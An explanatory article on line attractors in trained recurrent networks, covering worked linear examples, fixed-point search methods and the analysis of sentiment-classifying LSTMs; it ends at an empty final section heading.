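# Line attractors in trained recurrent neural networks: how they were found and what they show

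## What a line attractor is

A line attractor is a set of states, lying along a line, where a dynamical system can come to rest. A system that starts near the line moves onto it and stays where it lands. Because the system can rest anywhere along the line, its position can store a number, such as the angle of an eye or a running total of evidence. In the 1990s, neuroscientists used the idea to explain how a brain circuit keeps a value after the signal that set it has ended. Machine-learning researchers later analysed recurrent neural networks that they had trained on tasks such as judging whether a review is favourable, and found approximate line attractors that nobody had designed into the networks.

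A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, one per unit, from each item to the next. The list at a given time step is the network's state, h(t). From the state and the current input x(t), the network computes its next state:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

The function F contains the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. After training, the weights are fixed, and the network applies the same F at every step. If the network has a hundred units, its state is a point in a hundred-dimensional space, and the state traces a path through that space as the network processes a review word by word. A linear map called the readout then turns the final state into an answer. The state is a plain recurrent network's only memory of earlier words, so whatever the first word contributes to the answer has to remain in the state through every later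 word.

### A network with two units

Two units are enough to build a line attractor and to show the one thing about it that most people would guess wrong. Let the update be

h(t+1) = W h(t) + x(t), with W = [[1, 0.5], [0, 0.5]]

where the first inner bracket is the top row of the matrix. In words: at each step unit 1 keeps its value and gains half the value of unit 2, while unit 2 loses half of its own. The input then adds to both.

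A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged when the input stays constant. With the input at zero, any state of this network in which unit 2 is at zero is a fixed point, because unit 2 then adds nothing to unit 1. The fixed points therefore fill the whole horizontal axis, including (0, 0), (1, 0) and (−3.7, 0).

A fixed point is stable if the state returns to it after a small displacement, and unstable if the displacement grows. The points on this axis are neither. They are usually called marginally stable, which means that along at least one direction a displacement neither decays nor grows appreciably. A state displaced from (1, 0) to (1, 0.2) moves back toward the axis, and its distance from the axis halves at each step. A state displaced from (1, 0) to (1.2, 0) stays where it is.

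In a line attractor, states off the line return to it, and states on the line stay where they are. If W were the identity matrix, every state would be a fixed point, and the network would hold any number you gave it along with any noise. Khona and Fiete (2021) point out in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* that a system in this extreme case could integrate but would have no robustness. If states instead returned to the line but then slid along it, the stored number would change by itself.

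Researchers still identify line attractors by their marginal stability. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) applies this criterion to networks trained to remember the target of an eye movement, and finds that marginal fixed points dominate their state space. Strictly speaking, most trained networks have slow points, which are states that change so little per step that they count as fixed over the length of the task. "Attractor manifold" is the general term for a continuum of fixed or slow points that attracts nearby states, whether it forms a line, a plane or a triangle.

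### Which inputs last

If the two-unit network starts at (0, 0) and receives the input (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the line, its state jumps to (0, 1). With no further input, the state then moves through (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.25) and (0.875, 0.125) and approaches (1, 0), so the lasting effect of the input is to move the network one unit along the line.

If the network starts again from (0, 0) and receives the input (1, −1), the input pushes unit 1 by 1 in the direction of the line. The state goes to (1, −1), then (0.5, −0.5), then (0.25, −0.25), and keeps shrinking to (0, 0), until no trace of the input remains.

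Eigenvectors explain both results. A right eigenvector of W is a direction that W only scales, by a factor called its eigenvalue. W sends (1, 0) to itself, so its eigenvalue is 1. It sends (1, −1) to (0.5, −0.5), so its eigenvalue is 0.5. Any state is a mixture of these two directions, or modes. For example, (0, 1) is the first minus the second. Each step leaves the first part unchanged and halves the second, so the state approaches (1, 0). The line runs along the right eigenvector of the slowest mode, which here is (1, 0).

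The left eigenvector of a mode is used to find how much of that mode an input contains. It is a row of numbers that, when it multiplies W from the left, gives the same row scaled by the mode's eigenvalue. For eigenvalue 1 it is (1, 1), which means that the sum of the two units stays constant between inputs, since unit 1 gains whatever unit 2 loses. The lasting effect of an input is therefore its dot product with (1, 1), which is 1 for (0, 1) and 0 for (1, −1). The left eigenvector of the slowest mode is also called the selection vector because it determines which inputs have a lasting effect.

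If the network receives the inputs (0, 1), (0, 1), (1, −1) and (0, −1), in any order and with pauses of any length, its state ends up approaching (1, 0), because the network adds their respective contributions of 1, 1, 0 and −1.

Left and right eigenvectors tend to coincide in textbook examples. In Kleinfeld's lecture notes *Linear recurrent networks* (2022), two neurons each excite themselves and inhibit the other with equal strength. In the simplest version, the weight matrix is ½[[1, −1], [−1, 1]], which is symmetric, so its left and right eigenvectors are the same. The line runs along (1, −1), and only the difference between the two inputs has a lasting effect. The effect of a perpendicular input, which pushes both neurons equally, dies out. Ordinary training does not force weights to be symmetric, so knowing the direction of the line in a trained network is not enough to determine which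 inputs will move the state along it.

### From the example to a trained network

A trained network is almost never linear. Its update squashes or gates the activity of its units, so no single matrix W describes it everywhere. Close to a fixed point, though, a smooth function is nearly linear, and the matrix that stands in for W there is the Jacobian: a table of partial derivatives which lists how much each unit's next value changes for a small change in each quantity that feeds into it. The recurrent Jacobian, J_rec, takes the derivatives with respect to the state, and the input Jacobian, J_inp, takes them with respect to the input. Write Δh for the distance of the state from the fixed point. With the fixed point taken at zero input, the update becomes

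Δh(t+1) ≈ J_rec Δh(t) + J_inp x(t)

This has the same form as the two-unit network. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, used it to work out what a single word leaves behind. If λ is the eigenvalue of a mode, r its right eigenvector and ℓ its left eigenvector, scaled so that ℓ · r = 1, then after k further steps an input x contributes

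λ^k r (ℓ · J_inp x)

to the state through that mode, and the total effect is the sum over all modes. It is easiest to read from the right. J_inp converts the input into a push on the state. The dot product with ℓ measures how much of the push belongs to the mode. The factor λ^k shrinks that amount over time, and r gives the direction in which the remainder shows up. One complication is absent from the two-unit case: the Jacobian can differ from one fixed point to the next, so the line may curve, and the selection vector may turn as the state moves along it.

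Training rarely produces an eigenvalue of exactly 1, and a more useful quantity is how long the mode lasts. A mode with eigenvalue λ shrinks to |λ|^t of its size after t steps. Setting this equal to e^(−t/τ) gives the time constant

τ = 1/|ln|λ||

which, for an eigenvalue smaller than 1 in magnitude, is the number of steps in which the mode decays to about 37%. The fading mode of the two-unit network, at 0.5, has a time constant of about 1.4 steps. Near 1 the time constant rises steeply. The online reviews that Maheswaranathan and colleagues took from Yelp average about 175 words, which makes a convenient yardstick:

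| Eigenvalue | Time constant in steps | Share left after 175 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 9.5 | practically nothing |
| 0.99 | about 99.5 | 17% |
| 0.999 | about 1,000 | 84% |

Whether an eigenvalue of 0.99 is close enough to 1 depends on the task. A mode with that eigenvalue keeps 90% of its initial input over a ten-word sentence, but loses most of the opening over a long review.

### What it is easily confused with

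If the top-left entry of W is changed from 1 to 0.9, the network becomes a leaky integrator. The input (0, 1) now raises unit 1 to about 0.76 after three steps, and the value then decays to about 0.15 after twenty. The only remaining fixed point is (0, 0). A leaky integrator still adds up its inputs, but older inputs count for less and less. The difference between a leaky integrator and a line attractor is a matter of degree, since a linear network with an eigenvalue of 0.999 is also leaky, strictly speaking, but the leak is negligible if the task is short enough.

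A line attractor is different from a set of separate stable points. For example, a single unit with the update h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)), where tanh is a curve that flattens out at −1 and 1, has two stable points. It climbs to about 0.96 whether it starts at 0.2 or 0.4, and it settles at about −0.96 from any negative start. The unit therefore keeps the sign of its starting value but loses the size. No linear network can behave like this, because if two states are fixed under a linear update with no input, every weighted sum of them is fixed too.

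Miller (2016), in *Dynamical systems, attractors, and neural circuits*, notes that many closely spaced stable points can resemble a line attractor and perform integration, and are more robust than a true line. In principle, small pushes can distinguish the two. On a true line, the state stays wherever a push along the line leaves it, whereas in a row of separate points it returns to its starting point unless the push carries it past the region halfway to the next one. Even specialists use the label loosely. *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* uses the name "line attractor" for a model of eye control whose activity rises in steps, giving it multiple points along a line.

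A ring attractor meets the same two conditions as a line attractor, but its continuum of fixed points forms a closed loop. Khona and Fiete describe the standard case, the circuit that tracks which way an animal's head is facing. A full turn brings the state back to where it started, so a ring attractor can represent a heading but not a running count.

On a limit cycle, nearby states also converge to a closed loop, but they keep moving around it without any input, so no state on the loop is a fixed point. A limit cycle can still partly act as an integrator, because an input shifts the timing of the oscillation and the shift persists. Miller notes that reading the stored value requires comparing the oscillator with a second, undisturbed one, and that the memory wraps around after one full cycle.

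All of the marginal cases retain some noise along with their input. Noise that pushes the state off a line attractor fades, except for the part that the selection vector picks out, which adds to the total exactly as a real input would. These errors accumulate like a random walk, with a variance that grows in proportion to time. Khona and Fiete calculate that in a network of N units with independent noise in each, only about 1/√N of the noise falls along a line, or a tenth for a hundred units. Their estimate projects the noise perpendicularly onto the line. In the two-unit network, however, states return to the line at a slant, and the selection vector (1, 1) adds the noise of both units in full.

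### From a model of the eye to networks nobody designed

The human eye can hold its position in the dark for about 20 seconds. The command to move it arrives as a brief pulse, but the muscles need a steady signal for as long as the gaze lasts, so a circuit between the two has to add up the pulses and hold the total. Single neurons do this poorly. Kleinfeld considers a neuron whose activity fades with a time constant of 100 milliseconds and which excites itself with strength w. The feedback multiplies the time constant by 1/(1 − w), so w must be 0.99 to hold a value for 10 seconds, and at 1.01 the activity keeps growing.

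Kleinfeld credits David Robinson with proposing, before the 1990s, that a circuit could integrate by positive feedback. Seung (1996), in *How the brain keeps the eyes still*, added a geometric account of the whole circuit. He reinterpreted existing recordings from the neural integrator, a network in the brainstem and cerebellum, as evidence that its persistent patterns of activity form a line of fixed points that attracts nearby states. The line is like the bottom of a trough: states roll down the sides, and their position along the bottom corresponds to the position of the eye. Later experiments have supported the idea. Khona and Fiete cite work in which drugs that weakened the connections between neurons turned the circuit into a leaky integrator, as one would expect if feedback maintains the line.

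In a 1997 conference paper on learning continuous attractors, Seung warned that the term is an idealization, because any unevenness in the floor of the trough makes the state drift slowly. The caution still applies, and *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) proposes describing one well-known "line attractor" in trained networks as a slow one-dimensional manifold instead.

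Seung designed his 1996 model to have a line attractor. He allowed for learning mechanisms that would tune the feedback, but the goal of the tuning was to produce the line. The tuning also had to be precise. The later model in *Stability of the Memory Eye Position in a Recurrent Network*, which had more realistic neurons, needed positive feedback adjusted so that two nonlinear effects, threshold and saturation, compensated for each other. A model of this kind shows that a line attractor is sufficient to hold the eyes still, but finding the line in it afterwards is not a discovery, because the model was designed to have one.

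Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained their networks to label reviews correctly, and nothing in the training score referred to fixed points, eigenvalues or lines. Any mechanism that produced the right labels would have sufficed, and the architectures were capable of much more complicated ones. A line attractor in such a network is therefore a solution that training found, and training could have found a different one. Khona and Fiete distinguish the "inverse" problem of finding weights that produce a chosen attractor, which Seung was solving, from the "forward" problem of finding which attractors a given set of weights produces, which is the task in analysing a trained network.

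A network that must combine words from the beginning and end of a long review needs some way to retain information, so it was always likely to have one or more slow modes. But the task alone does not require the slow states to lie along a single curve, or deviations from that curve to shrink quickly. Checking for these two properties means searching the network's state space for points where its state stops changing, because they can't be seen by looking at the weights.

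## How fixed and slow points are found in a trained network

Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed a search that finds stable fixed points, fixed points that repel the network's state in every direction, and saddles, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others. It also finds places where the state slows down without stopping. Simulating the network without input finds the stable points, and running its equations backwards in time finds the repelling ones. Neither method finds saddles, because the state moves away from a saddle whichever way time runs. Saddles matter because they often sit between two stable points, where a small push determines which one the state goes to.

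### Minimizing the speed

Sussillo and Barak describe a network in continuous time. They write x for the state, and

dx/dt = F(x)

so F here gives the velocity of the state and not, as in the previous section, its next value. Eigenvalues shift accordingly. In continuous time, a mode persists if its eigenvalue is 0, decays if the eigenvalue is negative and grows if it is positive (for complex eigenvalues, the real part decides). They then define

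q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

which is half the squared speed of the state. It is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else, so looking for fixed points becomes looking for the lowest places in a landscape, and standard optimization software can do that. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the trained network on its task and record the states it passes through.
2. Pick a random sample of those states as starting points.
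3. From each one, adjust the state (the weights stay as they are) to lower q, until q stops falling or drops below a chosen cutoff.
4. Compute the Jacobian of F at the state where the search ended.
5. Read its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

If all the eigenvalues are negative, the point is stable. If a few are positive, the point is a saddle, and the state moves away from it along the corresponding eigenvectors. A point on a line attractor has one eigenvalue near zero, and the rest are clearly negative.

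In step 3 the state moves down the slope of q, which is generally not where the network would take it. The paper has a two-dimensional example:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂
dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

This system has stable fixed points at (1, 1/2) and (−1, −1/2), and a saddle at (0, 0). At the state (0.2, 0.1), the velocity is (0.096, 0), so if you let the system run from there, the state moves right and ends at (1, 1/2). If you instead lower q from the same state, x₂ shrinks first, and the state then moves left to the saddle.

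Near any fixed point, the velocity is approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian and δ is the displacement from the point, so q is approximately ½|Jδ|². Because squaring removes the sign, q rises just as much along a direction in which the state moves away from the point as along one in which it returns. Every fixed point is therefore a minimum of q, whether it is stable or unstable.

The exception is a direction in which J has an eigenvalue of zero, and a line attractor has such a direction. There the bowl becomes a trough with a nearly level floor. If the slow mode has an eigenvalue of −0.001, moving one unit along it raises q by only 0.0000005. The search quickly reaches the floor of the trough and stops near where it landed, because there is almost no slope left to follow. Many starting points therefore give many end points, spread along the line. The number of end points means little,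 since more starting points would have produced more of them.

### Slow points and ghosts

Sussillo and Barak also asked when it makes sense to linearize around a state that is still moving. Expanding the velocity around a candidate point x* gives a constant term F(x*), a linear term F′(x*)δ, a quadratic term ½δF″(x*)δ, and smaller ones. The linear description is useful where the linear term dominates:

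|F′(x*)δ| > |F(x*)|
|F′(x*)δ| > |½δF″(x*)δ|

Linearizing around a point is useful at displacements δ where the linear term is larger than both the constant term, which is the drift at the point itself, and the higher-order terms. At a true fixed point the drift is zero, so δ only has to be small enough for the higher-order terms to be negligible. At a slow point, δ must also be large enough for the linear term to outweigh the drift, which restricts it to a roughly ring-shaped region around the point. If the drift is too large, no such region exists, and the linearization is not meaningful.

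In a line attractor, the linear term is close to zero for a displacement exactly along the line, so the first condition fails in that direction however slow the point is. The eigenvalues describe well how fast the state returns to the line, but not how it drifts along the line. To learn that, one has to look at the leftover velocity F(x*) or run the network for a long time.

A second small system in the paper has a minimum of q where no fixed point exists:

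dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + 1/4 + a)
dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

A fixed point needs x₁ = x₂ and (x₁ − 1/2)² = −a. This has two solutions when a is negative. They merge when a reaches zero, and there are none when a is positive. But q still has a local minimum at (1/2, 1/2 + a/2), where the velocity is (−a/2, −a/2) and q equals a²/4. Sussillo and Barak call this the "ghost" of a fixed point. Trajectories from a wide area converge on the passage around it and slow down there.

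The Jacobian at the ghost is [[−1, 1], [1, −1]], which has eigenvalue 0 along (1, 1). It sends (1, −1) to (−2, 2), so the other eigenvalue is −2 (the paper's −√2 is a slip). The state moves toward the ghost along (1, −1) and drifts slowly along (1, 1). With a = 0.01, the speed at the ghost is about 0.007, so the state moves by about 0.07 in ten units of time, and for a task of that length the ghost is effectively a fixed point.

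Every ghost, not only the one in this example, has a zero eigenvalue and therefore a marginal mode. The slope of q equals the transpose of the Jacobian times the velocity, so where the velocity is not zero, the slope can be zero only if the Jacobian has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. If its other eigenvalues are negative, an isolated ghost has the same spectrum as a point on a line attractor, and the two can be distinguished only by looking at the surrounding states. On a line attractor, the slow points continue in both directions along the marginal mode, while the motion is faster on either side of a ghost like this one.

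### Three trained networks

Sussillo and Barak applied the search to three networks, each trained on a different task.

The first task was a three-bit memory, or "flip-flop". Each of three inputs delivers occasional pulses of +1 or −1, and each of three outputs has to hold the sign of the latest pulse on its own input while ignoring the other two inputs. The trained network had 1,000 units. The search started from 600 states along the network's trajectories and found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, lying between memories. The other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use.

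To check whether the network uses these saddles, the researchers tested the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), raising the strength of the input pulse from 0 to 1 in small increments. With stronger pulses, the state came closer to the saddle before returning to the old memory, until at some strength it crossed to the new one. This is much stronger evidence than the eigenvalues alone, because it shows the saddle's role in a transition that the task requires. Some of the 12 pairs of memories that differ in a single bit have more than one saddle between them, whereas networks that people design to store eight patterns don't have these extra saddles.

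The second network, with 200 units, had to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. Each input value makes the network a different dynamical system, so the search had to include the input. For every frequency, the search found a fixed point in the middle of the loop the state traces. The four slowest oscillations had a second fixed point outside the loop. Each central point had only two unstable directions, with a pair of complex eigenvalues, so the state spirals outwards from it. The imaginary part of these eigenvalues gives the rate of rotation, which closely matched the target frequency for all 51 inputs.

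That agreement is surprising because the loops run far from the fixed points, where we would not expect a linear approximation to hold. Sussillo and Barak therefore checked their second condition directly and found that the linear term was at least twice the size of the quadratic one on all 51 trajectories.

The third network is the closest to a line attractor. It had 100 units and received pulses of random size between −1 and 1, separated by 5 to 30 seconds. After each pulse it had to output the average of the last two. This requires remembering two continuous values, which a plane of fixed points can naturally store. The search found an approximate plane, a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, each with two eigenvalues near zero and 98 modes that decay quickly. When Sussillo and Barak later added noise to the recurrent weights, the sheet degraded but did not disappear.

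Sussillo and Barak also found two points on the sheet where q had fallen to about 10⁻²¹, which they treat as true fixed points. One attracts the state from every direction within the sheet, and the other is a saddle within it. Together they shape a very slow drift across the whole sheet. To show this drift, Sussillo and Barak ran the network without input for 1,000 seconds, while an ordinary trial lasted about 30 seconds. Over a trial, the network effectively has a plane attractor, but if left undisturbed for long enough, it would lose most of what it had stored. They note in the methods section that the two fixed points could be ghosts, since q is so flat near its minimum that the exact minimum is hard to locate, but at such low speeds the difference has no practical consequence.

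They then tested how much of the computation the slow points account for. They replaced the network with 2,000 linear systems, one for each slow point, and at every moment used the system whose slow point was nearest to the current state. The full network processed the one-second pulse, and then both versions ran for 20 seconds. When a pulse arrives, the network must store its value in the "latest" slot and move the old latest value to the "previous" slot. The linear systems had a mean squared error of 0.0067 for storing the new value and 0.074 for moving the old one. For values between −1 and 1, these are typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27. Linearization therefore explains very well how the network stores a new value, but only roughly how it moves the old one.

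### What the analyst has to choose

Most people who run this kind of search today can use existing software, such as the package released with *FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018). It takes a trained network, a set of starting states and one or more constant inputs, lowers q from each start, and returns the points it found with their Jacobians. It was written for TensorFlow and now also works with PyTorch. It accepts any function that maps an input and a state to the next state, as long as the software can differentiate it. The bundled example repeats the flip-flop task with a 16-unit LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates control what it keeps and what it overwrites. The package finds eight stable points, the same number as in the earlier network, which had a different architecture and more than 50 times as many units. The package's test suite, which compares its results with known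 fixed points, stopped working after software upgrades in 2022 and 2023.

The package automates the minimization, but the analyst still has to choose a cutoff for q, the starting states and the constant input. All three affect which fixed and slow points are found.

The cutoff is the easiest to translate into something concrete. Sussillo and Barak used values from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁴ for the moving-average network. The table converts some of their figures into distances, on the assumption that the state keeps its initial speed:

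| q | Speed per second | Distance in a 30-second trial | Distance in 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.014 | 0.42 | 14 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.00045 | 0.013 | 0.45 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000014 | 0.0004 | 0.014 |

With the loosest cutoff, the network's state could move noticeably from a "slow" point within one trial. For the patchwork of linear systems, they chose values just below 10⁻¹⁰, which they describe as a compromise. A stricter cutoff gives better linearizations but leaves no points in the parts of the sheet where the state drifts faster. A strict enough cutoff would have left only two isolated points, and a reader would not have guessed from them that the network stores anything in a plane.

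Cutoffs from different papers are also hard to compare because the definition of q varies. For their sentiment networks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues used the squared change in one step, divided by the number of units N, without the factor ½. For a network of 100 units, this gives a value 50 times smaller than Sussillo and Barak's formula gives for the same movement. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) bases the choice on the purpose of the analysis. It accepts a point, whether or not it is a local minimum of q, if the leftover movement is much smaller than the linear term. This rule applies Sussillo and Barak's first condition directly, and it seems more sensible than a fixed cutoff because what counts as slow depends on the nearby dynamics.

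Software defaults also affect which points are reported, and a reader may never see them. By default, rnntoolkit, a separate package for analysing recurrent networks, uses a tolerance of 10⁻¹² for q and a distance of 0.001 to tell points apart, and excludes points that lie too far away. The renn code, another such toolkit, has a function that removes any point without a neighbour within a threshold distance, though the default threshold is infinite, so it removes nothing. A low threshold makes a picture of a line attractor look cleaner, but it also removes any isolated fixed point off the line, which might have been worth knowing about.

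The starting states determine which part of the state space the search covers. Sussillo and Barak sample them from the states the network visits during its task, which makes sense because a fixed point that the state never comes near probably has little to do with the computation. *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs* (2023) does the same, running the search 10,000 times, and warns that the choice of starting states can matter a great deal in large networks. It also discards points too far from the network's trajectories.

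This policy assumes that the important fixed points are near the network's activity, which is not always true. In *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2023) calculated that the fixed points in a standard model of a chaotic network occupy one shell of the state space while the activity stays in another. The problem is milder in the sine generator, where the search reached the fixed points even though they lay well inside the loops. It is smaller still for line attractors, because the state spends most of its time on or near the line, and a search that starts there would miss the line only if it were badly set up.

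The fixed points a search finds depend on the input chosen for it. For the flip-flop and the moving average, Sussillo and Barak set the input to zero because the pulses are short and they were interested in the network's behaviour between them. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also used zero input, although their networks receive a word at every step, so their search finds the structure of the network's dynamics when no words are arriving.

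In the two-unit network from the previous section, the fixed points depend on the input. With zero input, they fill the horizontal axis. If the input is held at (0.1, −0.1), which has no lasting effect, the line of fixed points moves to unit 2 = −0.2. If the input is held at (0, 0.1), which has a lasting effect, there are no fixed points. After a short transient, the state moves at 0.1 per step for as long as the input lasts, as an integrator should under constant input. An analyst who minimized q under that input would still find a line of points, at unit 2 = 0.1, but they would all be ghosts rather than fixed points.

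### Searches that miss less

The method runs many local descents, so it can miss some fixed or slow points. Running it from more starting states makes this less likely, but one can't tell from the results how many points are missing.

Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, measured the gap by comparing two searches. For their own search, they pick a direction c and trace the set of states whose velocity is parallel to c. This set contains every fixed point, because a fixed point has zero velocity, which counts as parallel to any direction. In Sussillo and Barak's first example, the states with purely horizontal velocity form the line x₂ = x₁/2, which passes through the fixed points (−1, −1/2), (0, 0) and (1, 1/2). In a large network the set is a long, winding curve, and the search has to take small steps to stay on it.

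On one network of 64 units, the walk found 694 fixed points that an existing solver missed. The solver, which looks for local minima of the speed, found 476 that the walk missed. Even the combined set may be incomplete. The computed speed at a fixed point is almost never exactly zero, so Katz and Reggia rejected a point only if its speed exceeded the largest possible rounding error. They also checked that the doubtful cases were too few to account for the difference between the two searches.

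You can find every fixed point of a network of ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and respond linearly above it. Once you know which units are on, the whole network is linear, so you can solve for its fixed point exactly and then check that the solution switches on the same units. But N units have 2^N on-off patterns, or about 10³⁰ for 100 units. Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, proved that far fewer patterns need checking if the recurrent weights have low rank, meaning that they confine the state to a few dimensions. With rank 2, the state lives in a plane. Each unit's threshold cuts the plane along a straight line, and 100 lines can divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions. Solving one small set of equations per region then finds every fixed point. They used this method on a network they had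 fitted to the activity of a second network, which remembered an angle using an approximate ring attractor.

*Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023) introduced SCYFI, a heuristic that searches full-rank ReLU networks for fixed points and for cycles, in which the state returns to the same place after several steps. The solution to a region's equations often lies outside that region, in which case it is not a fixed point of the network. SCYFI then starts its next attempt from that solution. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) adapts the procedure to networks that run in continuous time. Neither version applies to the LSTMs among the sentiment networks, because their gates follow smooth curves, so searching those networks still finds only a sample of the points.

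Finding the fixed points also does not show which starting states lead to which attractor. Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, presented an algorithm that traces the boundaries between states that go to different attractors. Such a boundary is the stable manifold of a saddle, the surface formed by the states that flow into it. The algorithm starts in the saddle's linear region, where the eigenvectors along which the state approaches the saddle define the surface exactly. It places sample points on this piece of the surface, runs the network backwards to carry them into neighbouring regions, fits a flat or curved piece through the points that arrive in each region, and repeats. Running the network forwards instead traces the unstable manifold, along which the state leaves the saddle.

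Running a network backwards works only if each state has a single predecessor, which training does not guarantee. Eisenmann and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training that discourages violations of this condition, and report that applying it to 1% of the linear regions was enough to make the network almost fully invertible. Because the penalty is applied during training, it is harder to use this method on a network that somebody else has already trained.

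One test case was a 15-unit network trained to choose between two options. It had two stable points, one per choice, with a saddle between them, and the algorithm reconstructed the boundary that passes through the saddle. The stable points were about 0.34 and 0.32 from this boundary, so the network gave the two choices nearly equal weight.

Eisenmann and colleagues define these invariant manifolds for points whose modes all clearly grow or decay. The slow mode of a line attractor does neither, so these are not the attractor manifolds of the previous section. Their method also has numerical trouble when a network mixes fast and slow modes, because the sample points spread out along the fast directions and hardly vary along the slow ones. They compensate by adjusting the density of the samples. The method suits networks that store information in separate stable points, but if the earlier search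 for fixed points misses a saddle, the method also misses that saddle's boundary.

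## Counting positive and negative words along a line

Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied the fixed-point search to networks that had learned to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. They trained four kinds of recurrent network on each of three collections of English text: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 strongly worded film reviews from IMDB, and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 11,855 sentences from film reviews. The simplest kind, the vanilla network, recomputes every unit at every step. The other three have gates that let a unit keep its old value. The update-gate network has one gate per unit, the GRU has two and the LSTM has three. For each of the twelve combinations of network and collection, they analysed the network that did best on a validation set. Their main example is the LSTM trained on Yelp, and most of the numbers below are for that network.

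To choose between two labels, a network only needs to keep track of one number, the balance of the evidence so far. But plots of the LSTM's individual units over the first 150 tokens (roughly, words) of a review show a tangle of curves with no obvious relation to sentiment. With more than two labels, a network needs to keep track of more numbers, and Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, found triangles and larger shapes instead of a line.

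The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to study the states that the LSTM passes through while reading 1,000 test reviews. Two or three directions account for about 90% of the variance. The states of an untrained LSTM reading the same reviews spread over many more directions, so the low dimension comes from training. In the plane of the top two directions, the state starts near the middle and drifts toward one side during a favourable review and toward the opposite side during an unfavourable one. Words like "amazing" and "horrible" move it in opposite directions, and neutral words hardly move it.

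This looks like a line attractor, but other mechanisms could produce much the same picture. The network could have two stable points, one per label, with the state gradually falling toward one of them, or it could be a leaky integrator whose only fixed point is in the middle. Maheswaranathan and colleagues listed four things that should hold if the network has a line attractor. The fixed points should lie along a line, and the line should be aligned with the readout. The fixed points should attract nearby states and be marginally stable. Positive and negative words should push the state in opposite directions, and the network should then carry each push along the line.

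### A line of slow points

With the input set to zero, the search started from states that the network visits while reading and found about 500 points with q below 10⁻⁸. At such a point, a typical unit changes by less than 0.0001 per step, so it would move by less than 0.02 over a 175-word review even if it kept changing in the same direction. Other cutoffs for q gave similar results.

The choice of zero input matters little. The average word vector is almost zero (its length is below 0.008), and linearizing around this average instead made no difference. The points therefore describe the network's behavior for an average word as well as for no input.

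The researchers projected the 500 slow points onto the plane they had already fitted to the states, and the points lay along a curve. The plane captured a very high share of the points' variance even though it had been fitted without them, so the slow points are in the same part of the state space as the activity. To check the flat projection, the researchers also used locally linear embedding, which gives each point a coordinate based only on which points are neighbours in the full state space. This coordinate, which runs from −1 to 1, matched the point's position along the curve.

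Neither rival mechanism would produce this. Two stable points would give two clusters, perhaps with a saddle between them, and a leaky integrator would give a single point.

The readout computes one number, w · h + b, from the state h, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The sign of this number decides the label, so moving the state at right angles to w doesn't change the label. The researchers found that the long axis of the curve, which they call m, is aligned with w, so the network's position along the curve closely tracks its current answer. The state after each word therefore gives a provisional label for the review, although the network was trained only on labels for whole reviews.

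### How long the network holds its position

To test whether the slow points attract the network's state, the researchers started the network from random states in its normal range and ran it without input. The state's speed, as a fraction of its length, approached zero within a few steps and was often small to begin with. They concluded that the network spends most of its time close to a fixed point.

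A low speed doesn't prove that the state has reached the line, though. If a mode has an eigenvalue of 0.99, a state displaced along it moves back by only 1% of the remaining displacement per step. The state therefore moves slowly from the start, and over a third of the displacement is left after a hundred steps. One needs the eigenvalues to find out whether the network has such modes.

Nearly all of the network's modes fade within a few tokens. The slowest mode has a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two have time constants of about 100. By the end of an average Yelp review of 175 words, the slowest mode therefore retains most of the first word's contribution, while the next two have lost most of it.

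The trained LSTM has very few slow modes. The rest decay quickly, so the network discards most of each word's effect on its state and keeps a small, specific part. A gated network can also hold information by setting all its gates to keep the old values, but it would then have a slow mode for almost every unit.

The two modes with time constants of 100 tokens complicate the picture of a line. Over several thousand tokens, they decay quickly and the network has only one slow direction. But a displacement along either mode partly remains at the end of an average Yelp review, so the state can still be some way off the line. The researchers acknowledge that several slow modes probably contribute to the network's performance, but they analyze only the slowest.

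The slowest time constant also varies along the line, from hundreds to thousands of tokens. After 175 steps, the network would keep 56% of a word's contribution at a point where the time constant is 300 tokens, and 94% where it is 3,000. How well the network remembers the start of a review may therefore depend on how favourable the review has been so far. An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Maheswaranathan and colleagues pointed out that the leftover speed probably varies from point to point as well, and asked whether the network accumulates evidence faster where it drifts faster.

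The time constant is also ambiguous because its formula takes an absolute value, so eigenvalues of 1.001 and 0.999 both give 1,000 tokens. Over 175 steps, the first mode grows by 19% and the second shrinks by 16%. This difference is tolerable for one review, but a state on a slowly growing mode would eventually move to one end of the line. The researchers report that nearly all the modes are stable, so some of those with eigenvalues closest to 1 may be unstable.

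### What one word leaves behind

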